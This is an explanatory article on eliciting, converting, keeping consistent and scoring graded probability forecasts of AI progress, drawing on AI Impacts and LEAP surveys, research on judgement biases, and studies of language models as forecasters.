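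A prediction market can produce a graded forecast from a set of contracts at rising thresholds. Suppose three contracts each pay $1 if the best score reaches 70%, 80% and 95% respectively. If traders agreed with the invented forecast, the prices would be about 80, 55 and 20 cents. A trader can also bet that the score will land in a band, by buying the 80% contract and selling the 95% contract. This costs 35 cents and pays $1 only if the score is at least 80% but below 95%, because at 95% or above the trader collects $1 on the first contract and owes $1 on the second.

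Market prices respond to news within hours, whereas a panel has to wait for its next survey. But prices are only approximate probabilities, particularly near 0 and 1. If a contract trades at 3 cents in January, a trader who is certain it is worthless has to tie up 97 cents until the end of the year to earn 3 cents by betting against it. That is a return of 3.1%, less than some savings accounts pay, so the contract can stay overpriced.

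### Converting one form into another

To get the median score from the invented forecast, find the two thresholds on either side of 50%. The chance of at least 80% is 0.55 and the chance of at least 95% is 0.20, so the median lies between those scores. The simplest way to locate it is linear interpolation. If P(a) and P(b) are the threshold probabilities at scores a and b, the score x that the outcome has probability p of reaching is

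x = a + (b − a) × (P(a) − p) / (P(a) − P(b))

Filling in the numbers gives 80 + 15 × (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.20) = 82.1. The same formula gives 72% as the score with a 75% chance and about 93% as the score with a 25% chance, so the forecaster's middle half runs from 72% to about 93%.

Linear interpolation assumes, without the forecaster having said so, that probability is spread evenly within a band, so that a score between 80% and 81% is as likely as one between 93% and 94%. This assumption makes little difference to the median, because 0.50 is close to the stated 0.55. If half the probability in the band lay between 80% and 84%, spread evenly within each part, the median would move only from 82.1% to 81.1%. The score with a 25% chance would also move by about one point, from 92.9% to 84 + 11 × (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.175 = 91.9%.

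The upper figure could move much further if the probability were spread less evenly within the band. If nearly all of it lay just above 80%, the score with a 25% chance would also be just above 80%.

Scores in the tails are harder to estimate because the outer bands have no stated outer edge. For example, the score that the best system has a 90% chance of reaching lies in the band under 70%, which holds 0.20 of the probability. If that band starts at zero, spreading the probability evenly puts the score at 35%. But a record score can't fall, so if the best system already scores 60%, the band runs from 60% to 70% and the answer is 65%. At the top, the estimated ceiling of 99% keeps the possible error small, and the score with a 10% chance comes out at 97%.

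Interpolation can mislead for a forecaster like the second one from earlier, who expected either a jump or almost no progress. This forecaster puts a probability of 0.75 on scores under 70%. With a current record of 60%, interpolation gives a median of 66.7%, but the forecaster probably has 61% or 62% in mind. Adding a threshold at 65% would show whether the forecaster's median is below that level.

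Converting probabilities into dates works the same way, but it needs answers for several dates. Mayland gave the Millennium Prize question 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, which puts his 50% date two and a half years after the 2030 deadline. His 90% date can't be calculated, because the remaining 20% covers both a solution after 2040 and no solution ever, and his answers don't show how to divide it between them.

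### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The form of the question affects the forecast, which would not happen if people carried a complete set of probabilities in their heads. The best evidence comes from the surveys of AI researchers run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 editions. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues took part, a response rate of 15%.

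The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents, chosen at random, answered in the "fixed-years" form, giving the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half answered in the "fixed-probabilities" form, giving the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Everyone kept the same form throughout the survey.

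The even-odds date was 34 years away for the fixed-years group and 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group. The groups were assigned at random and so probably held similar views beforehand, which means the form of the question produced most or all of the gap. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers and falls between them.

The gap is just as clear before any curve fitting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw medians. In the fixed-probabilities group they were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Linear interpolation between those answers allows a comparison with the other group:

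| Years after the 2023 survey | Median when asked for a probability | Implied by medians when asked for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 77% |

The same pattern appeared in Grace's 2016 survey and again in 2022. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also found it in a 2019 survey of a similar population, which used a slightly easier definition of human-level machine intelligence. In a regression controlling for respondents' backgrounds, the fixed-probabilities form was associated with timelines 57% shorter.

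The cause is unclear, but people may take each form of the question as a hint about which answers are reasonable. A list of 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest that the event is decades away, while a request for the 10% date invites people to think of the earliest plausible year. Some respondents also misread the task. Grace and colleagues discarded 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, all from people who had given lower probabilities for later dates in other answers. Those people may have given a separate probability for each period, when the question asked for the probability that the event would happen by each date.

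In the newest edition, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the even-odds date for all tasks moved to 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis included 1,580 responses from 19,874 invitations. The five-year shift since 2023 is much smaller than the 17-year gap between the two forms, but it can still be a real change of opinion if both editions mixed the forms in the same proportions. The date itself is far less certain than the direction of the shift.

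The effect may be weaker, or even reversed, for forecasts that end within a year, where respondents have recent scores to go on. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the date question drew the more cautious answer. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, doubling about every seven months. When asked for a date, the median expert gave 2030 as the even-odds year for 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of at least two years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, and "eight hours or more" may describe a harder test than an eight-hour horizon.

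### Fitting a curve to three answers

To combine the two groups, AI Impacts needs a probability for every year, but each respondent gives only three points. Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. This smooth curve rises from zero towards 100%, and two numbers determine its shape. They then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, so fitting one to a respondent's three answers usually changes at least one of them. Adamczewski found that the worst fits matched two answers and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

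The fitting procedure tolerated this because it minimised squared differences between probabilities. On that measure, replacing 90% with 99.98% is no worse than replacing it with 80%, since both miss by about ten points and have a squared error of about 0.01. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability r, it is

−[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]

When a respondent gives p = 0.9, the log loss is 0.33 if the curve also gives 90%, 0.36 if it gives 80% and 0.85 if it gives 99.98%. The log loss therefore penalises a curve for near-certainty that the respondent never expressed.

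The gamma curve also reaches 100% eventually, so it assigns no probability to "never". Zhang and colleagues warn that this probably makes the combined curve too steep, and that readers should be careful with its distant tail.

These faults greatly affect some individuals' forecasts but barely change the combined one. Adamczewski refitted the 2023 data with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly moved. Taking the median of the curves instead of averaging them had a much larger effect. Suppose five people give 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 90% for some year. The mean is 37% and the median is 10%. In a later year, when most people are confident and one or two remain doubtful, the median is higher than the mean. The median forecast therefore starts lower and ends higher, so it looks more certain. Adamczewski prefers the median, but has very low confidence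 that it is an improvement.

Averaging the years themselves does not work. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so one such answer in 200 adds half a million years to the mean.

A forecast with three thresholds on a benchmark seldom needs a fitted curve. The scorer can use the stated probabilities directly, and a reader who wants the median can interpolate. Fitting a curve helps when forecasters answered different forms of the question, or when comparing surveys with different fixed years.

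### Intervals built from bands

Psychologists have also found that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain an uncertain quantity, the ranges are usually too narrow and contain the true value well below 90% of the time. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, instead divided the whole range of possible answers into bands, asked participants for the probability of each, and calculated 90% intervals from the results. In three experiments, these intervals contained the true value considerably more often than intervals that participants stated directly. People who had first worked through the bands also gave better intervals when they later stated them directly.

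For the invented forecast, the calculation cuts 5% of the probability off each end. If the current record is 60% and the ceiling is 99%, the lower limit is 60 + 10 × 0.05/0.20 = 62.5%, and the upper limit is 95 + 4 × 0.15/0.20 = 98%. A forecaster asked directly for a 90% interval might have said "70% to 90%" and noticed only when placing chips that scores outside that range also deserved some.

*Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which participants were strongly overconfident when they produced intervals for an unknown quantity. The overconfidence almost disappeared when participants instead stated the probability that a given interval contained the quantity. The researchers tentatively suggest that people remember a few similar cases and treat their spread as the spread of all possible cases. A small sample usually understates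 the full spread. For example, the range from the lowest to the highest of four randomly chosen values covers, on average, only 60% of the population they came from.

Asking forecasters to produce an interval is like asking for levels at fixed probabilities, while asking them to judge a given interval is like asking for probabilities at fixed levels. These experiments support using fixed thresholds or bands for a graded AI forecast, provided that the bands cover every possible outcome. However, the experiments concerned quantities in general rather than AI progress, and they do not show which group in the AI Impacts surveys was closer to the truth.

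### A question settled by a vote

Some levels have no published number that shows whether they have been reached. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), the Forecasting Research Institute lets its own panel, LEAP, decide. In spring 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked for the year this will happen, if it does.

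The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same publication instead describes the level as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. These are different levels, and a panel voting decades from now would need to know which one applies.

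The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming that it happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A reader could easily take this to mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the 50% applies only within the 80% of cases where the panel agrees at all. Multiplying gives the overall probabilities:

| Date | Probability if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
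| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall probability passes 50% in about 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is again about 40%.

The 40% is approximate because it multiplies two medians that may belong to different people. Imagine two panels of three experts. In both, the probabilities of agreement before 2100 are 50%, 80% and 95%, and the conditional probabilities for 2050 are 30%, 50% and 90%. Only the pairing differs:

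| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Median overall probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel A | 80% × 30% = 24% | 95% × 50% = 47.5% | 50% × 90% = 45% | 45% |
| Panel B | 80% × 90% = 72% | 95% × 30% = 28.5% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 28.5% |

The product of the medians is 40% for both panels, and it is wrong for both. Multiplying each expert's own two answers before taking the median corrects the error.

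A forecast of a vote also differs from a forecast of the event. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, made this point about an earlier LEAP question on whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that the panel would vote "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress was rapid and 20% if it was not. The chance of a "rapid" vote is then

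0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

An expert who believes 23% would therefore honestly answer 36% when asked about the vote. The two numbers are equal only if the expert trusts the panel completely or expects its two kinds of error to cancel out.

The actual question asked about the event even less directly, since it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. The institute's report first presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. After criticism, the institute changed the text to say that experts expect 23% of panelists to choose it. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably did too.

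Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the scenarios themselves. The slowest one already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Someone who expects less than that has to choose "slow" as the best match, and may become more optimistic just from seeing that scenario presented as the minimum.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended the use of votes because, without a vote, people in 2030 might still disagree about which scenario had come true, and nobody could score the forecasts. He added that a stubborn panelist who will always vote "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of how the others will vote. titotal agrees that questions must be scorable, but proposes asking experts first for their own probability of each scenario and then for their probability of each result of the vote. This makes the survey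 longer, but it separates what experts expect of AI from how they expect the panel to vote.

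## Keeping the probabilities consistent with one another

Each related question added to a survey gives respondents another chance to contradict themselves. The questions in a graded forecast all concern the same score, so some combinations of answers are inconsistent.

### The rules

If one level includes another, it cannot be the likelier of the two, so a coherent forecast for the invented benchmark satisfies

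1 ≥ P(at least 70%) ≥ P(at least 80%) ≥ P(at least 95%) ≥ 0

Equivalently, the bands' probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one. Someone who gives 0.60 to human level and 0.65 to fully solved has implicitly given the band between them a probability of −0.05.

Similarly, the probability of reaching a level by an earlier date cannot exceed the probability of reaching it by a later one, because a record score cannot fall. The invented forecaster gives a probability of 0.20 that the benchmark will be solved by the end of December, so the probability that it will be solved by the end of June can be at most 0.20.

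The third rule links neighbouring levels:

P(solved) = P(human level) × P(solved given human level)

In the invented forecast, the last term is 0.20 / 0.55 = 0.36. This means that if the best score reaches 80% during the year, the forecaster gives it a 36% chance of also reaching 95% by the end of the year. Many people who would put 0.20 on "fully solved" without much thought would hesitate to give that 36%. If the forecaster decides on 15% instead, the probability of reaching 95% should be 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.08, unless the 0.55 was also a careless estimate.

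For the forecaster who expects a jump, the same calculation gives 0.20 / 0.22 = 0.91. The two forecasters assign the same probability to the top level but disagree sharply about what would follow from reaching human level.

The condition needs careful wording. "Given that the best score reaches 80% at some point in 2026" includes cases where this happens in late December, leaving almost no time for further progress that year. The probability of reaching the next level by the end of the year should be higher if the condition is "given that it reaches 80% in March."

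Coherence is a low standard. A forecast of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 satisfies every rule, even if the best system currently scores 5%.

### Levels that only look nested

The ordering rule applies only if reaching the higher level guarantees reaching the lower one. Thresholds on a single score always meet this condition, but levels defined by different tasks often do not. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper and when it would be able to research and write one. The even-odds dates were 12 and 19 years away, respectively. A question writer might treat these tasks as successive levels of research ability, but a system could write a good paper and still fail to reproduce someone else's experiments. A forecaster can therefore expect writing to come first without being inconsistent, though that would be an unusual view.

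Levels can also fail to nest when they specify different test conditions. Suppose "human level" meant at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, and "solved" meant at least 95% with the Provider Adapter. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so it would have solved the benchmark without reaching human level.

The question writer can check whether two levels are nested by trying to describe a result that reaches the higher level but not the lower one. If such a result is possible, adding the lower level's condition to the higher level ("and has also replicated a published paper") fixes the problem.

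### What a contradiction costs

Suppose the earlier forecaster, who gives 0.60 to human level and 0.65 to fully solved, will buy or sell a contract on each level at those prices, and each contract pays $1 if its level is reached. An opponent can sell them the "solved" contract for 65 cents and buy the "human level" contract from them for 60 cents, leaving the forecaster down 5 cents before either contract settles.

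If the best score stays under 80%, neither contract pays and the loss remains 5 cents. If the benchmark is solved, the forecaster collects $1, owes $1 and again loses 5 cents. If the score reaches 80% but not 95%, the forecaster owes $1 and collects nothing, for a loss of $1.05. The opponent needs no knowledge of AI to make this profit. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Few forecasters offer to bet any amount on either side of their own numbers, so the argument may seem artificial. But the contradiction also costs the forecaster accuracy, without any betting. Replacing both numbers with 0.625 lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome:

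| Outcome | Error of 0.60 and 0.65 | Error of 0.625 and 0.625 | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 80% | 0.3600 + 0.4225 = 0.7825 | 0.78125 | 0.00125 |
| 80% to under 95% | 0.1600 + 0.4225 = 0.5825 | 0.53125 | 0.05125 |
| 95% or more | 0.1600 + 0.1225 = 0.2825 | 0.28125 | 0.00125 |

Not every correction has this guarantee. Lowering the 0.65 to 0.60 also removes the contradiction, but the total error rises from 0.2825 to 0.32 if the benchmark is solved.

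Changing both probabilities to 0.625 reduces the total squared error whichever outcome occurs. This can be seen on a plot with the probability of human level on the horizontal axis and the probability of a solved benchmark on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The point (0.60, 0.65) lies just outside the triangle, and (0.625, 0.625) is the nearest point on its edge. Total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome, and moving a forecast from outside the triangle to the nearest point on its edge brings it closer to all three corners.

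Bruno de Finetti began the study of this connection, using squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a version for any continuous proper scoring rule. Every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, while any alternative to a coherent forecast has a higher total penalty in at least one outcome. Their proof uses the same argument as the drawing but replaces squared distance with a more general measure of distance. The theorem assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate events. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) obtains similar results without that assumption.

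The guaranteed improvement depends on the size of the contradiction. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster assigns 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a second event that includes it. A coherent forecast of 0.60 and 0.90 scores better in all three possible outcomes, by 0.035 in two of them and by 0.735 in the third. Correcting a contradiction of five percentage points guarantees a gain of only about a thousandth of a point, so the contradiction matters more as a sign that the forecaster has not thought about the two levels together.

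### Why people contradict themselves

A more detailed story often seems more probable, although adding detail can never make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described to students Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. They asked 142 of them whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. That option cannot be more likely, because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. This error is known as the conjunction fallacy.

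Forecasters, too, can judge two events together to be likelier than one of them alone. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. In an AI forecast, "a new training method lets a system solve the benchmark" could seem likelier than "a system reaches human level" for the same reason, so a level's description should not include a cause.

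People also assign a higher probability to something when the ways it could happen are listed separately. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death of Americans. On average, the students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate rose from 32% to 53% when the question listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. A survey that asked separately about scores of 95% to 97%, 97% to 99% and over 99% could inflate the total probability of scores above 95% in the same way.

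Making the answers sum to 100% does not remove the problem. In five studies, Fox and Clemen (2005, *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*) found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for whatever categories the question offers. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

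A simple formula shows how this could affect a graded forecast. Let b be the probability that a forecaster would give a band after full reflection, n the number of bands, and w the strength of the pull:

stated probability = (1 − w) × b + w × (1/n)

If w = 0.25 (a value chosen only for illustration) and there are four bands, a considered probability of 0.20 for "fully solved" becomes 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21. If the question writer splits the top band into two, the two halves receive two of the five equal shares, and their total becomes 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

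The pull towards equal shares may also explain some of the benefit that Haran, Moore and Morewedge found in asking for bands. Equal shares spread probability into the tails, where overconfident people put too little. The same pull would make forecasters who were not overconfident less accurate.

### How many levels, and in what order

If the bands are already about equally likely, a pull towards equal shares changes little. With w = 0.25, the invented forecast of 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.20 becomes 0.21, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.21 (rounded), and the probability of at least human level falls from 0.55 to 0.54. The pull distorts the forecast more when the forecaster expects a jump. It raises the combined probability of the two middle bands from 5% to 16%, which hides most of what made the forecast distinctive.

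This is a reason to place the three or four thresholds at scores that a few informed people consider roughly evenly spread across the likely outcomes, and not to divide the top of the scale more finely than the bottom. If a threshold has to be far out in the tail because it marks something meaningful, such as "fully solved", the question writer should expect the probabilities people give for it to be somewhat too high. Two surveys with different bands aren't directly comparable, even if they share a threshold.

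Asking only for threshold probabilities does not avoid the bias toward equal shares. A yes-or-no question has two categories, so the bias would pull answers toward 50%, and with the same w a considered 0.20 would become 0.275. Threshold and band questions are likely to distort answers differently, so it is worth using both. The forecaster can state the threshold probabilities, see the band probabilities they imply, and revise any that look wrong.

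Forecasters should see all the levels before answering any. Starting with the easiest level is convenient because each answer is then an upper limit for the next. The conditional question ("if it reaches 80%, how likely is 95%?") works best afterwards, as a check. A forecast built entirely from conditional answers is always coherent, but the errors multiply. If three conditional answers are each a tenth too high, the probability for the top level will be about a third too high (1.1³ = 1.33).

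Counting cases can also help. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher number for the second group. When Tversky and Kahneman instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, about 25% did. A forecaster can similarly imagine 100 ways the year might go and count those in which AI reaches each level.

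### All tasks and all occupations

The largest apparent contradiction in AI forecasting comes from the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents their main question, about when machines could do every task. They asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than those machines.

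Respondents put it much later in all four surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 survey, in which full automation of labour reached even odds after 122 years. Portfolio gives the figures for the newest edition:

| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
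| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but the researchers still do not know what causes it. It also appears when respondents are asked for probabilities instead of dates. Among the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities, the median for 20 years ahead was 30% for all tasks but, in the raw answers that Adamczewski lists, only 2% for all occupations.

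*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, so the groups' answers could differ without anyone contradicting themselves. The Istanbul study also compared separate groups, but its longer description plainly contained the shorter one. In the AI survey, the two definitions are worded differently, and so are the questions around them.

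One difference is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this cannot explain much of the gap between the answers. If everyone agreed with the two medians for 20 years, the chance of full automation would be at least 0.30 times the chance of no disruption. For the chance of full automation to be as low as 2%, the chance of no disruption would have to be under 7%, and hardly any AI researcher can have been that pessimistic about the next two decades of science.

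Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Other answers in the same survey suggest that this was not the main cause. Respondents expected that in 17 years AI would be able to install the wiring in a new house, and the occupations they named as likely to be among the last automated were most often in computing and mathematics.

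Two explanations seem more promising. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and forecast when employers would actually replace people, which depends on law, custom and investment as well as technology. Also, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would take especially long to automate, before they were asked about all occupations. Going through ways full automation could fail should make failure seem more likely, just as listing diseases made a natural death seem more likely. Respondents who were asked about "every task" had no such list.

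On this evidence, the gap probably comes more from how people read and approached the questions than from contradictory beliefs about one event. Asking the same people both questions, with and without the list of jobs, would test this directly. Until someone runs that test, neither date is a safe summary of what AI researchers believe.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same question and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He did this partly because the results were being quoted selectively. Of the seven papers he found that cited either result from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and none gave only the later date. Pooling prevents this selective quotation, but if respondents took the questions to be about different events, the pooled date isn't a forecast of either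 event.

Misquotation can also make the gap look less strange than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the gap as a framing effect but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is the definition Müller and Bostrom used in their own survey. Automating most professions is easier than automating all of them, so under that definition a later date for full automation would be coherent.

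### Combining several people's forecasts

If the same people had answered both AI Impacts questions, and each had kept their answers in the right order, the group medians would have been in the right order too. The same holds for any graded forecast. Suppose the median probability for "at least 80%" is 0.50. Then at least half the group gave that level 0.50 or less. Those people also gave "at least 95%" 0.50 or less, so the median for the higher level cannot exceed 0.50. The medians can be out of order if different people answer about different levels, or if some skip the hard ones.

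Medians of band probabilities are less well behaved, as three invented forecasters show:

| | Under 70% | 70% to under 80% | 80% to under 95% | 95% or more | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Chloe | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Median of each band | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Bands from median thresholds | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

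The last row is calculated by adding up each person's bands to get their threshold probabilities, taking the median at each threshold (0.80, 0.50 and 0.10), and subtracting to get the bands. Dividing the band medians by 0.85 would also make them sum to one, but it would put the chance of at least 80% at 0.65, although the median forecaster gave it 0.50.

Averages avoid the problem, because the mean of several coherent forecasts is always coherent, though extreme answers affect it more.

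Adamczewski found that taking the median of the years at each probability gave the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities at each year, and suspected that this was a theorem. The proof is short for an odd number of people with continuous, steadily rising curves. A person gives at least 50% by 2040 exactly when their 50% date is 2040 or earlier, so a majority meets the first condition exactly when a majority meets the second. The same argument works for any other year and probability. With an even number of people, the usual averaging of the two middle answers can make the two curves differ, though this hardly matters in a large survey.

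The same reasoning applies to scores. Suppose an odd number of forecasters each give the score they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching. The median of those scores is also the score for which their median probability is 50%, provided that each person's probabilities fall steadily as the score rises. Organizers can therefore ask a panel for either scores or probabilities and get the same group median if its members answer both forms consistently, but the AI Impacts surveys suggest that people often don't.

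### Language models as forecasters

Researchers increasingly use large language models to make forecasts, and a model's consistency is easy to test because researchers don't have to wait for outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote sets of logically related questions and asked the model each question separately. Their ten checks included the ordering rule, which says that if P implies Q, then P cannot be more likely than Q, and the product rule for conditional probabilities. They tested models from 2024, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's o1-preview.

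The researchers measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Their version of the Dutch book uses an automated market whose prices move as the trader buys, so its profits differ from those in the 5-cent example. They ignored profits below 0.01, because even a sensible model's forecast may change from 48% to 50% between runs. Forecasts of 60% for human level and 65% for fully solved contradict each other, but they pass the check because the guaranteed profit is only 0.003. Near the middle of the scale, a pair of forecasts fails only if the higher level's probability exceeds the lower level's by about ten points. Near the ends, a smaller difference is enough, so 1% for human level and 5% for fully solved fails.

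This tolerance matters for graded forecasts whose thresholds are close together. The forecaster who expects a jump gives 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20. If a language model's probabilities were centered on the same values but varied by two or three percentage points between runs, they would often be in the wrong order.

More consistent models also tended to forecast better. Paleka and colleagues compared the size of the contradictions with Brier scores on questions that had already resolved, leaving out any forecaster that scored worse than always answering 50%. The two were positively correlated, and for some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. Other checks were poor indicators of accuracy.

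However, making a model more consistent did not make it more accurate. The researchers built a system that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. It became more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but not on others, and its forecasts of the original questions did not improve. This does not contradict the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a better total over all the related questions but not a better forecast for each one. In the earlier example, changing 0.65 to 0.625 makes the forecast for "solved" worse if the benchmark is solved, even though the sum of the two errors gets smaller.

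Later work has had more success by changing how models reason or learn. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model by rewarding accurate forecasts. The contradictions among its forecasts became smaller, even though it was not trained to be consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts a cluster of related questions, then examines the model's reasoning on each one to resolve disagreements. This system improved both consistency and accuracy, whereas the 2024 system adjusted only the numbers.

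The way researchers ask seems to affect how often language models break the ordering rule. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, systems that receive each question separately commonly violate even the simplest rules, for example by giving a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models scored very well on consistency across the outcomes of a single event, both for outcomes that imply one another and for outcomes that exclude one another. The two results are compatible if models keep their numbers in order when those numbers appear side by side. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) elicits probabilities both in separate conversations and in a single chat, and treats consistency within one chat as the weaker property.

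Requesting all the levels in one prompt is therefore the better way to get a usable graded forecast from a language model. To test whether the model has a stable view of the benchmark, a researcher can ask about each level several times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count how often a harder level gets a higher probability than an easier one.

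## Scoring one graded forecast

Suppose the best score on the invented benchmark is 83%, which reaches human level but does not solve the benchmark. The forecaster gave that band a probability of 0.35. Three scoring rules are common for forecasts like this one, and a lower score is better on each.

The Brier score over bands is Brier's original version, which runs from 0 to 2 and adds up the squared errors of all the bands:

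Σ (p − o)² = 0.20² + 0.25² + (0.35 − 1)² + 0.20² = 0.565

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the band that contains the result:

−ln p = −ln 0.35 = 1.05

The ranked probability score works with threshold probabilities. If P is the probability of reaching a threshold, and O is 1 if the result reached it and 0 if not, the score is the average of (P − O)² over the thresholds:

[(0.80 − 1)² + (0.55 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.094

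Swapping the probabilities of the two lowest bands gives scores under 70% a probability of 0.25 and scores from 70% to 80% a probability of 0.20. The table also includes the forecaster who expected a jump.

| Band probabilities, lowest band first | Brier score over bands | Logarithmic score | Ranked probability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.565 | 1.05 | 0.094 |
| 0.25, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.565 | 1.05 | 0.102 |
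| 0.75, 0.03, 0.02, 0.20 (jump) | 1.564 | 3.91 | 0.404 |

The swap moves five percentage points of probability further from the result. The ranked probability score changes because the chance of at least 70% falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The other two scores stay the same because they don't depend on the order of the bands.

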